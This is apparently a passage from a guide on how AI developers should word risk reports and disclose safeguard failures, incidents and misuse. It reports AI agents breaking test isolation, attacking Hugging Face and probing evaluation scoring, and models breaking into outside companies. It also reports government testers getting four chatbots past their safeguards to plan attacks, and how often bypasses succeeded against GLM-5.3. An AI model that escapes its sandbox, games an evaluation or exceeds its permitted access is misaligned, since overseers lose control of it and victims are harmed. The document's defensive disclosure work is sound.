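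It is more practical to define a risk rating such as "low" by the evidence behind it and what would change it than by a probability. Past cases rarely support a precise figure for a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) defines the ratings for its own criticisms this way. It calls an issue "significant" if it adds real uncertainty to a claim but doesn't affect Anthropic's main conclusion, and "critical" if it makes METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. METR agreed with Anthropic's rating of "very low but not negligible", but complained that Anthropic had never given even a rough idea of how often a model would have to misbehave to suggest dangerous goals. Without such a benchmark, outsiders cannot tell whether a new incident should change the rating.

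The invented developer could replace Passage D with:

> "As of 1 December, we judge that this model, with the safeguards our customers face, poses a low risk of helping someone cause mass casualties. By 'low' we mean that in our tests the model gave people no clear advantage over other available tools. If that changes, we will restrict access. This rating does not cover fraud, for which we have already banned an account."

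A reseller can still quote the word "low", but his payment company can look up the sentence and see that the rating depends on safeguards that his service removes. The date lets readers see when someone is still quoting the sentence after a revision. The last sentence keeps a bank from mistaking a rating about mass casualties for one about its own problem. The developer may use this definition only if it ran such tests, and a result as imprecise as Hong and colleagues' would be weak support for "no clear advantage".

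### Writing the sentence that people will copy

A sentence that obeyed every rule would contain two versions of the model, three scores, an interval and a date, and hardly anyone would quote it accurately. The author has to decide which conditions go in the summary and which can wait until the paragraph below. A good principle is to keep any condition whose removal would reverse the reader's impression. For Passage A, these are the lack of safeguards, the practice targets, the number of failures and the result for the product. The interval changes how confident readers should be, but it doesn't reverse the impression, so it can follow. The summary could read:

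> "Without safeguards, the model completed 12 of 40 practice network attacks, up from 5 for its predecessor; the version customers use completed 1."

Here the author has moved "without safeguards" back to the front, where it is easy to cut, because the longer subject made the sentence clumsy. The sentence is now easier for honest readers but slightly easier for hostile ones to misquote. The author can use the wording that is harder to misquote in the body of the card.

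Hong and colleagues end their abstract with a similar compromise, writing that "mid-2025" models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex procedures "but were associated with a modest performance benefit". The sentence includes the date and both findings. A critic could fairly object that "modest" sounds firmer than the result, since the interval includes no benefit, although people with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

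Before approving a summary, the reviewer can ask a few colleagues who haven't read the card to turn the summary into an advertisement, a threat and a reassurance, using only its words. If any of these is convincing and misleading, the wording it uses needs more work. The reviewer can also ask an AI model for a one-line summary of the card, since many readers will now meet it that way. The August report, for example, mentioned an internal model called Model 2 that Anthropic had no plans to release. An AI-generated summary on an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, attributed the decision not to release it to concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity (OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026)). Anthropic told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. Mowshowitz thought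 danger was one of several plausible reasons, but the summary presented it as fact. A developer that announces an unreleased model should give its reason for not releasing it in the same sentence.

### The charge that alarming disclosures are marketing

Many people suspect that AI companies publicise the dangers of their models because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. Some critics, like Yann LeCun, also suspect that the companies want regulation that suits them. If these suspicions are right, careful wording does not address the problem, because the developer wants the alarming quotation to spread.

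The charge that AI companies publicize danger to promote themselves is plausible for some disclosures. Saying that a model can attack networks impresses investors and security customers as well as regulators, and announcing a stronger model that nobody can buy makes a company look ahead of its competitors. But companies also have reasons to play down danger. A company that wants to sell its model to hospitals, for example, gains nothing from a headline linking it to heinous crimes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pointed out that AI companies have little incentive to be honest about the risks when so much money and power are at stake.

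Mowshowitz replies that the August report contained a lot of alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. He had been skeptical of the reports at first, and his praise assumes that Anthropic did not omit something worse. His argument is strongest for admissions of failure, because they make poor publicity. For example, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside companies, and Mowshowitz stresses that it did not notice the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted a review. In April it admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and called its standard of rigour insufficient for more capable models. Claims about a model's power are harder to defend in this way, because the same sentence can be both an honest warning and good publicity.

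Readers can check whether a company reports flattering and unflattering results the same way, even though its wording can't prove its motives. The hypothetical developer can report the same 40 exercises in the same format for every model, including the failures, the baseline and the result for the version customers use. If the next model completes only 9, the developer should report that as prominently as it reports this model's 12.

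## Reporting safeguard failures, incidents and misuse cases

System cards mostly report tests, while accounts of safeguard failures, incidents and misuse describe something that has already worked for somebody. Both attackers and the people who have to stop the next attempt can therefore learn more from these accounts. Careful wording helps less here than it does with test scores, and it matters less than who learns the details first.

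### The order of steps

When a developer discovers a failure, it should first save the logs, because every later step depends on them. It should then contain the failure, for instance by closing accounts, stopping a test or tightening a filter. Next it should tell the people who can fix the underlying weakness, who may work at other companies, and then the people at risk, such as the owners of a breached network. After that, it should give the public a short account. It can publish more detail once that detail has lost most of its value to attackers.

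Each step informs a larger group than the last, which gives the smaller group time to act first. Developers sometimes have good reason to break this order. If people are losing money while engineers work on a fix, the developer should warn them at once, even if the warning alerts the thief. If the weakness has already leaked, staying silent only makes it harder for defenders to respond.

A developer cannot always contain an incident before the public learns of it. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

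California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. These reports go to officials, so the deadlines don't force a developer to publish early.

First accounts often contain mistakes, which is another reason to keep them short. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations, and that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

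### Deadlines in software

Software researchers have an established practice, called coordinated disclosure, for the steps between containment and publication. The finder first tells the people who can fix the weakness, then tells the public once it is fixed or a deadline has passed.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to patch a flaw. If the vendor issues a patch in that time, Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the patch, so that people have time to install it. If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes anyway, though a vendor that is nearly ready can ask for 14 more days. When attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

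In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which, about a week after reporting a flaw, it announces the affected vendor and product and when the 90-day deadline ends, but gives no technical details. The team was concerned about companies that build other people's code into their own products and are slow to pick up fixes. An AI developer could similarly announce that it has found a gap in a safeguard and when it will publish an update. The announcement would reveal little if the safeguard covers many subjects and languages.

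### Why models are harder to patch

Developers can rarely fix a weakness in a safeguard as completely as a software flaw. The US Government Accountability Office's *Malicious use of generative AI* cites findings by NIST and others that no AI system can be fully secured. One reason is that a model cannot easily tell a malicious request from a harmless one. A developer can block a prompt that got through and still miss a reworded version of it. Whoever finds a weakness should therefore agree with the developer at the start on what counts as a fix, for example that fewer than 2% of a new set of test requests get through. Someone other than the engineers who repaired the filter should write those requests.

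For a model on the developer's own servers, 90 days is probably too long, because the advantage of the private route disappears quickly, as the calculation for Passage C showed. The further 30 days are unnecessary because customers have no patch to install.

Several developers can also have the same weakness. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2026, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Safeguards activated in all four, and investigators got past all of them with common techniques. If a researcher reported a shared weakness to only one of these companies and published once that company had fixed it, the others would learn about it at the same time as attackers.

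Telling every affected company before the public also has a drawback, because a secret is hard to keep when many companies share it. In June 2017, Google researchers told several chip makers about the processor flaws later called Meltdown and Spectre. The companies planned to announce them together on 9 January 2018, but outsiders began to guess what the patches were for, and the announcement came six days early. AI developers that share a safeguard gap therefore need a short deadline and a statement ready in case the news gets out.

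Downloadable weights, the files that make up a model, cause the most difficulty. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that several developers had released altered versions within days. Z.ai could strengthen the version on its own servers and build better safeguards into its next model, but a disclosure deadline would not fix the copies already in circulation. It would only give other people time to protect themselves.

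### Warning defenders before a release

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes adapting the process for reporting software flaws to dangerous AI abilities. An ability is "dual-use" if it can serve both attack and defence, as finding software flaws can. A finder, such as a developer or an independent researcher, would report the ability to a coordinator, ideally inside the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to the agencies and companies that can act on them. The public would hear later, so that these defenders have as much time as possible to prepare.

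In both of the proposal's worked examples, the fix is made outside the model. In the first, testers find a hacking ability before a model's release, and government and developers use that ability to protect critical infrastructure. In the second, an improved open-source biological design tool makes designing pathogens noticeably easier, and the government tracks progress and gradually develops countermeasures.

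O'Brien and colleagues also identify obstacles. Many of the experts they interviewed thought existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Companies unsure of the definition might report everything to avoid liability, which would overwhelm the coordinator, or report too little for fear that the law would not protect them. The proposal also relied on a 2023 executive order that required developers to report to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The coordinator would also be a tempting target, because it would hold a list of the most dangerous things unreleased models can do.

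Anthropic has tried something similar without a government coordinator. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same team at Anthropic concluded in September that models with comparable abilities had arrived, so the defenders' head start lasted about five months. Anthropic announced Mythos at the start of that period instead of the end, and scammers soon registered web domains that used the name.

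The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) covers weaknesses and incidents as well as abilities, and separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority after a particular event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it.

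The Forum's own members follow the first of these under their March 2025 agreement, which lets recipients use what they learn only for safety and security, such as improving safeguards or testing their own models. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies but describes none of them, so outsiders cannot verify the claim.

The Forum warns that companies would share less with each other if sharing a concern automatically triggered a duty to report it to a regulator. It also warns that a reporting deadline that assumes the company already knows the root cause will produce premature, unreliable reports. A first notice should therefore separate what the developer has confirmed from what it suspects.

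The Forum also wants authorities to define reportable incidents narrowly and to leave near misses to voluntary channels. This would prevent large numbers of trivial reports, but it would also spare the Forum's members work and embarrassment. If OpenAI's agents had only exchanged messages on an unapproved board and never attacked Hugging Face, regulators might not have learned of the episode under a narrow rule.

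### What three investigations published

Anthropic's November 2025 report described the stages of the espionage campaign and estimated that its model had done 80% to 90% of the work. It also disclosed that the model had sometimes invented login details, which makes the report less useful to anyone advertising AI as a flawless hacker. Anthropic said it had banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

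The security consultant who complained that the report lacked indicators of compromise was right, at least for organisations that Anthropic had not contacted. A network administrator can search old records for a particular internet address, but not for "an AI model working quickly". Because attackers can change an address in minutes, publishing a list mostly helps defenders find past break-ins. Anthropic could have given the indicators to national cybersecurity agencies and told readers whom to ask for them. It had done part of this three months earlier, when it shared indicators from the extortion case with the authorities and said so in its public account.

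Readers can compare two accounts of the attack on Hugging Face, both published on 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical report, and the other is METR's independent investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

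These findings let readers judge how serious the failure was without helping anyone break out of a test environment. METR's conclusion about the motive is also more credible than OpenAI's own would have been, since OpenAI had an interest in making its agents' behaviour look harmless. Anthropic could have answered Congress in a similar way about its own models' break-ins that summer, by having an outside investigator read the logs and publish findings without releasing the logs.

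GAO withheld the most detail. Its investigators gave two of the four chatbots a bomb scenario and the other two a scenario about attacking the electricity grid, and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. The developers did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO named the four products but labelled the results "Platform A" to "Platform D". It also withheld the prompts and techniques because they could help others repeat the experiment, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* quotes a GAO director who told its reporter there was "rigorous internal debate" about publishing at all.

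Hiding which platform did what was sensible because it kept attackers from picking the weakest one and prevented a comparison that the evidence could not support. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

GAO's secrecy about its prompts also made safeguards harder to fix. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic asked for any further detail that would let it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI was able to replay the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model. It said the model generally produced more refusals and safer alternatives, but nobody outside the company checked this. GAO had good reason to withhold the prompts from the public but little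 reason to withhold them from the four companies. The report came out several months after the tests.

GAO's summary also says the chatbots produced viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months", a claim that a recruiter for a violent group might quote. When Anthropic asked whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search, GAO replied that measuring a speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. GAO could have published the 12 hours it measured and left out the comparison. Withholding the prompts does not reduce this risk, because the claim can encourage someone who never sees them.

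### Naming a competitor's weak model

The team at Anthropic went further than GAO by naming a model with weak safeguards, GLM-5.3. The model built complete exploits for flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers were less public about flaws in ordinary software. According to Kumari, they privately told a browser's maintainer about new flaws they had found with GLM-5.3, and were reviewing flaws in other products for disclosure.

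The best argument for naming GLM-5.3 is that doing so revealed little that wasn't already public. Z.ai itself had drawn attention to the model's hacking ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, and would give selected security partners access first. On 17 September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable downloadable model yet. By then people had also published altered copies. Naming the model let companies that use it know to add their own filters, and let network owners know they could no longer assume that attackers lacked such a tool.

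Critics object that the report gives criminals choosing between models a well-known company's word that GLM-5.3 is capable and easy to misuse. There is no published evidence that anyone chose the model for this reason, but the report contains the information such a person would want. The Frontier Model Forum's earlier tiers would have withheld a model's name from the public if its weakness could significantly increase biological risk, though they were not written for hacking.

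Anthropic also had a commercial interest. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* says that companies with closed models are losing customers to cheaper downloadable ones, but calls it speculation that this motivated the report. Supporters of open models argue that these models keep power over AI from being concentrated in a few companies, as Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute does in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). These supporters will naturally be suspicious of a warning from one of those companies.

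Tom's Hardware also doubts that the danger is as great as Anthropic suggests. It estimates that renting enough hardware to generate 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) with the full model would cost $8,422 and take eleven and a half days. That would deter a casual attacker but not an extortion gang expecting a large ransom. The cost of removing the safeguards is a weaker obstacle because one person can pay it and share the modified model.

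On balance, naming the model was defensible, because Z.ai and CAISI had already publicised its abilities and no patch could reach the downloaded copies. The published results also gave a success rate for each bypass technique, which is harder to defend. Customers and governments needed to know that simple methods usually work, but knowing which one works best helps only attackers.

It would also help if the warning came from someone who does not sell a rival product. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had already described the previous model's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed" in July. CAISI has its own bias, since it belongs to a government competing with China, but it is not trying to win customers. A developer that publishes such a warning should tell the model's maker first and state its commercial interest.

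A Lawfare commentary calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on securing their systems instead. If that is right, a report like Anthropic's is most useful when it identifies what network owners should repair, and naming the model matters less.

### Passage E: the banned fraudster

In Passage E of the invented draft, the fraudster used the model to write messages that appeared to come from a bank's security team and told customers to move their savings to a "safe" account. For each signal, the reviewer should ask who could act on it and how hard it would be for a fraudster to change it.

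| Signal in the draft | Who can act on it | How hard it is to change | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone numbers in the messages | Telephone companies, the bank | Very easy | Share at once; publish only if customers still need a warning |
| The story that the messages told | The bank's customers | Hard, because the story is what persuades people to pay | Publish |
| Payment card linked to an earlier banned account | Payment companies, other AI developers | Takes a new card and perhaps a new identity | Share privately, as far as privacy law allows |
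| Unusual pattern of requests that set off the developer's alarm | The developer, other AI developers | Easy for anyone who knows the pattern | Share with other developers; keep from the public |

In 2013, the security analyst David Bianco made a similar ranking of attackers' traces, called the "pyramid of pain". An attacker can replace an internet address in a moment, but has to work much harder to change habits and tools. Bianco was thinking of defenders who use the traces to block attacks. But a habit that is hard to change may become easy to change once a published report shows the attacker that it gave him away.

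This is why the pattern of requests needs the most protection. If the alarm catches 40 of 50 fraudulent accounts a month, and publication leads half of those 40 to change their behavior, 20 more accounts a month will go undetected until the developer finds another signal. Publishing the pattern would have almost no benefit, because a bank never sees the requests that a fraudster sends to an AI model and so could not use the information.

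The story is different, because customers who have read about it may recognise the next message that uses it. Other fraudsters could copy the script, but they are unlikely to learn of it from Passage E, because banks have warned about "safe account" fraud for years. If the script were new, the developer should tell the banks first and then tell the public what customers should refuse to do, without reproducing the persuasive wording.

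Fraudsters will adapt even to a careful disclosure. Some will move to another company's model, which is a reason to warn other developers before publishing. Others will notice that the developer left out details and will vary everything they can think of, which takes time and leaves them unsure whether they have changed the right thing. A few may try to get innocent customers banned by impersonating them and imitating the published signals, so the developer should not close an account because of a public signal alone.

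The passage could also serve as an advertisement if it dwells on how much money the fraudster made or how convincing the messages were. The revised version should explain what the model contributed and how the case ended:

> "In October we banned an account that had used our model to translate and polish messages that claimed to come from a bank's security team. The messages told customers to move their savings to a 'safe' account, which no bank will ever ask you to do. The person running the account already had the script and a list of telephone numbers. We have given the numbers in the messages to the bank and the telephone companies. We have also shared the signals that exposed the account with other AI developers, but we are not publishing them because they still help us find similar accounts. We do not know how many people lost money."

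Every sentence in the disclosure would have to be true, including the one about other developers. A bank that was not involved may want more detail, so the developer should include an address where fraud teams can request it, and check who they are before answering. Once the developer has replaced its alarm with a better one, it can publish the pattern the old one looked for, so that researchers who study AI misuse can use it.

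## Checking redactions and watching what happens after publication

Developers can also make the opposite mistake of removing information as dangerous when it is only embarrassing or commercially valuable. The invented developer's rewritten card withholds several details for safety reasons, and someone who didn't write it should check that publishing those details would be dangerous.

### The suspicion that safety is an excuse

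Critics have some reason to be suspicious. GovAI objects that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and compares this to a student "grading its own homework".

AI companies also disclose little in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring exercise, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. They were most secretive about their training data and the computing power used for training. According to Stanford University (2025), the 13 companies fell into three groups, scoring around 75, 35 and 15.

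The fall from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* explains that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original criteria and the first to include Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The new criteria may also be part of the reason Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, since adding companies doesn't affect an individual score.

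The index does not record why a company didn't disclose something, but training data and computing power interest competitors more than criminals, so safety is unlikely to be the main reason for the largest gaps. The earlier May 2024 edition provides better evidence. Stanford researchers asked 14 developers to report on their own models, and each released new information on an average of 16 of the 100 indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024). The companies evidently had no strong reason to withhold this information, since they released it when asked.

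Companies sometimes publish embarrassing facts that they could have redacted on security grounds. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) points out that the gap Anthropic disclosed in its safeguards went unnoticed for eleven months. Once a developer has closed such a gap, attackers gain nothing from knowing how long it lasted, but readers learn something about how well the company monitors its own safeguards.

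### What outside reviewers do

An outsider who has read the full text can tell the public whether the redactions are fair. Anthropic's policy sets rules for such reviews of its risk reports. Reviewers must be experts in testing for dangerous abilities and know how such tests can mislead. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and their income and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They get the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic withholds only what the law or its legal rights require. Anthropic then asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

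The reviewers judge the redactions as well as the report's argument. Without revealing the redacted text, they describe how much Anthropic cut and whether they agree with its stated reasons. They also consider whether the cuts balance the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redacted text bears on their disagreements with the report. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

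Anthropic promises this review only for "significantly redacted" reports on models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and it decides for itself whether a report qualifies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, can request a review at any time. Mowshowitz notes on his blog, thezvi, that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. Anthropic says it limited the promise because no established organisations or procedures exist for this work. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help create them by committing to work with them.

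Anthropic appears to have used outside reviewers more often than its policy requires, and METR has now reviewed parts of several of its reports. In the earliest review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion partly because of a redacted passage about how much more capable Claude Opus 4 could be than an earlier model. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the passage in the public text, and Anthropic did. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, so readers could be confident that the rest was complete.

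In its March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR examined five redactions. Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR broadly accepted these labels, but noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. It also thought the safety label should have mentioned operational security. METR judged that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without greatly improving the public's understanding, but that Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm to itself. METR had to read the redacted text to make these small corrections.

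A reviewer who looks only at redactions can miss larger omissions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had no redactions to comment on, but the section it reviewed relied heavily on unpublished tests and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published more of this evidence. It did find an inaccurate sentence, which claimed that none of the 16 staff surveyed thought Claude Opus 4.6 met the threshold in question, when one had never directly answered. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as anything below 50%, which is weak support for a risk rating of "very low". METR agreed with the rating because of outside evidence, but called the evidence in the report inadequate.

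Reviewers can tell readers in one sentence whether redactions affected their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". In an online comment about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the kinds of material METR had removed, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of them had affected the conclusions.

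However, reviews usually arrive late. METR (2026) published its review of the Opus 4.6 report on 12 March, a month after the "heinous crimes" headline. According to METR's list of publications, its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report came out on 20 October and 5 November. By then, most people who were going to quote the report had probably done so. A developer that wants the review to influence what people repeat should have it finished before publication and print the reviewer's statement next to the result.

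### Independence and leaks

METR did its March and May reviews under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. METR reworded one minor point in March to protect confidential information, made no redactions in May, and hopes to end the general veto. Even an unused veto matters, because the public sees only the reviews a company allows. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people could have noticed if one was never published.

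Reviewers also depend on developers for access to models. They can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, and at least one developer has given METR free use of its public models. A reviewer who needs access to future models has a reason to soften criticism of the current report. Anthropic's rules on income and financial interests don't remove this pressure. A developer can reduce it by publishing the terms of access and using more than one reviewer.

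Each reviewer who holds the redacted text is another person it could be stolen from. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, an attacker had stolen an access key from an application that a researcher had accidentally exposed to the internet, and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of credits for public models. In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to the most advanced models, probed METR's systems with the help of AI agents. During the same period, a flaw in one of METR's public pages exposed unpublished test data, including some data from sensitive models that should not have been in the database. An independent researcher reported the flaw. METR believes that the attackers never found it and took no sensitive information.

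A leak does less damage if reviewers receive only what they need. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of information about safeguards. The table applies them to Passage C.

| Level | What the evaluator sees | What a reviewer of Passage C could check | What a leak could give attackers |
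|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | List of safeguards, known weaknesses and types of incident | That the developer has recorded the gap | A hint that the gap exists |
| Substantial | Design and measured performance of the filters | That 81% really is the lowest rate, and which subjects the missed requests covered | The weak language, and some idea of how the filter works |
| Comprehensive | Direct access to the filters and their data, including prompts written to defeat them | How the filter performs in languages the developer never tested | Prompts to copy, and perhaps the filter itself to practise on |

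The middle level is enough to judge whether the developer should withhold the language. A reviewer who also had to judge whether the filter was good enough would need the highest level and enough time to use it. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU code considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most model evaluations, but that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

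To limit leaks, they suggest temporary access, permissions restricted to what each person needs, and records of who opened which file. They also warn that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

### A log of cuts and two readings

Few developers have outside reviewers, so most checking has to happen inside the company. The procedure suggested here is supported only by argument, because no developer appears to have published a trial of a similar one.

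When authors remove something, they log the kind of text it was, the harm or loss they expect from publishing it, what readers get instead, who approved the cut and when the cut expires. They keep the removed text in a separate file with tighter access, because a log that contained it would be especially useful to a thief. The approver should not benefit from the cut. On the expiry date, the approver must either publish the text or justify the cut again. Publication shouldn't be automatic, since the weakness it describes might still exist. Authors should also list important evidence that never entered the draft, or they will repeat the problem METR found in May.

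Someone who did not write the card then reads the public version with instructions to misuse it. This reader spends a day trying to work out the withheld details from the remaining text, earlier cards and the company's other pages, with an AI model's help. The reader also tries to write an advertisement and a threat using the whole card, as colleagues did earlier with only the summary. Nobody should tell this person what the authors cut, because an answer seems easy to guess once you know it.

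The closest evidence that this would work comes from tests of computer systems. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had a similar result at OpenAI. A document is a different kind of target, but its authors are at the same disadvantage as the engineers because both mostly check whether their work does what they intended.

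A different person reads the full draft and the log to find what the public is owed. This reader asks who would act differently if they knew the withheld detail, whether the notice gives the real reason for the cut, and whether the remaining text leaves a false impression. One person should not do both readings, because someone who has spent a day imagining how criminals could use the draft will tend to overestimate the risk. If the two readers disagree, a third person decides and records why.

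### Three cuts in the invented draft

Suppose the log for the invented card has three entries. The first two concern the weak language in Passage C and the testers' tools in Passage B. The third is new. The original version of Passage E mentioned that the developer's alarm had flagged the fraudster's account 23 days before anyone closed it, and the head of the team responsible removed that sentence.

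| Text removed | Reason in the log | Approved by | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the weaker language, and the filter's rate in each language | Public safety | Head of security | 1 March |
| Tools and prompts that raised the score from 6 to 12 | Public safety | Head of testing | In one year |
| The 23-day delay in closing the fraudster's account | Public safety | Head of the abuse team | Never |

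The developer should keep the cut in Passage C. The hostile reader made five guesses from the 40 languages the model supports, and all were wrong. This is only modest reassurance, because another reader might guess better. The second reader objected that speakers of the language had a right to a warning. The card's general warning and the private notices to businesses partly answer that objection. The cut's expiry date matches the date of the promised public update.

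The cut in Passage B should stay, but with a different label. The second reader asked for evidence that the tools would help anyone outside the company. The testers tried them on two models that anyone can download, and the scores hardly changed, because the tools relied on a feature of the developer's own model. A competitor could still learn from their design. The developer should therefore replace its earlier notice, which gave both safety and commercial reasons:

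> "We have left out the tools and prompts because they are commercially valuable to us. When we tried them on two downloadable models, they made little difference."

Because of this change, a lawyer has to confirm that the tools qualify as a trade secret, and the developer can't cite public safety if an outside evaluator asks to see them. The safety reason could become valid again, so the developer should schedule another test in the log for when a stronger downloadable model appears.

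The developer should reverse the cut in Passage E. The second reader pointed out that the bank needs the dates to search its records for victims, and that the person who approved the cut was responsible for the delay. The hostile reader noticed that fraudsters might be encouraged to learn that a flagged account had survived for more than three weeks. That was a fair concern, but the developer has since fixed the problem, and can say so:

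> "Our alarm flagged the account 23 days before we closed it. We now review flagged accounts within a day."

If the delays were still happening, the developer would have a real safety reason to withhold the sentence temporarily, and the log entry would need an expiry date tied to the repair. Either way, the word "never" should have made the approver's colleagues suspicious.

### Searching for reuse

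Before publication, the reviewer chooses a few phrases that people are likely to copy, such as "completed 12 of 40 practice network attacks". After publication, someone searches for them every week for the first month and every month after that. An unusual combination of words and numbers makes a phrase easy to find, even if it isn't vivid. The searches should include shortened and translated versions, since a seller will drop the word "practice" and a foreign broadcaster will translate the sentence. News sites, online marketplaces and scam warnings are easy to search, but the developer may need a specialist firm to search criminal forums.

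METR's March review ends with a "canary", a long string of random characters that makes copies of a document easy to find in large collections of text. The canary may show that someone has copied the whole document, but a person who quotes one sentence won't include it.

For each match, the searcher records the wording, what it leaves out, who published it and when. If a developer published these records, including the searches that found nothing, it would supply some of the direct evidence of misuse that is now missing.

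### Correcting a misquotation

A public correction can spread the false claim it corrects. Suppose 300 forum members see an advertisement for a tool that "completed 12 network attacks", and the AI developer replies on a page that 300,000 people read. If 1% of those readers remember only the claim, the correction has misled 3,000 people, ten times as many as saw the advertisement.

The developer should therefore aim its reply at the people who saw the misquotation. It can write to a journalist and point to the full sentence. It can ask a hosting company to remove a fraudulent advertisement, and warn the police if people are losing money. A public reply makes sense when many people have seen the claim or when strangers are receiving threats that use it. The reply should begin with the correct facts and leave out the seller's name and wording:

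> "In our tests, the version of the model that customers use completed 1 of 40 practice network attacks. A test version without safeguards completed 12. We do not sell that version, so do not trust anyone who offers it."

The developer can also put this text next to the result in the card, so that the target of an extortion email who looks up the quotation will find the explanation with it.

### Revising and deleting

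OpenAI (2026) first described the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, then added dated updates above the original text on 29 July and 26 August. People who follow an old link see the newest information first and can still check what OpenAI originally said.

Reviewers also need to date their revisions. METR (2026) published two versions of its May review, one of Anthropic's report as METR received it and one that allowed for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends the original version and explains the differences in an appendix. With both versions available, readers can still tell what the criticism referred to if the developer later corrects its report.

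A change note that names the removed detail can create a hazard, because readers would then know what to look for in an old copy. A note such as "We removed a detail about our filter" is specific enough.

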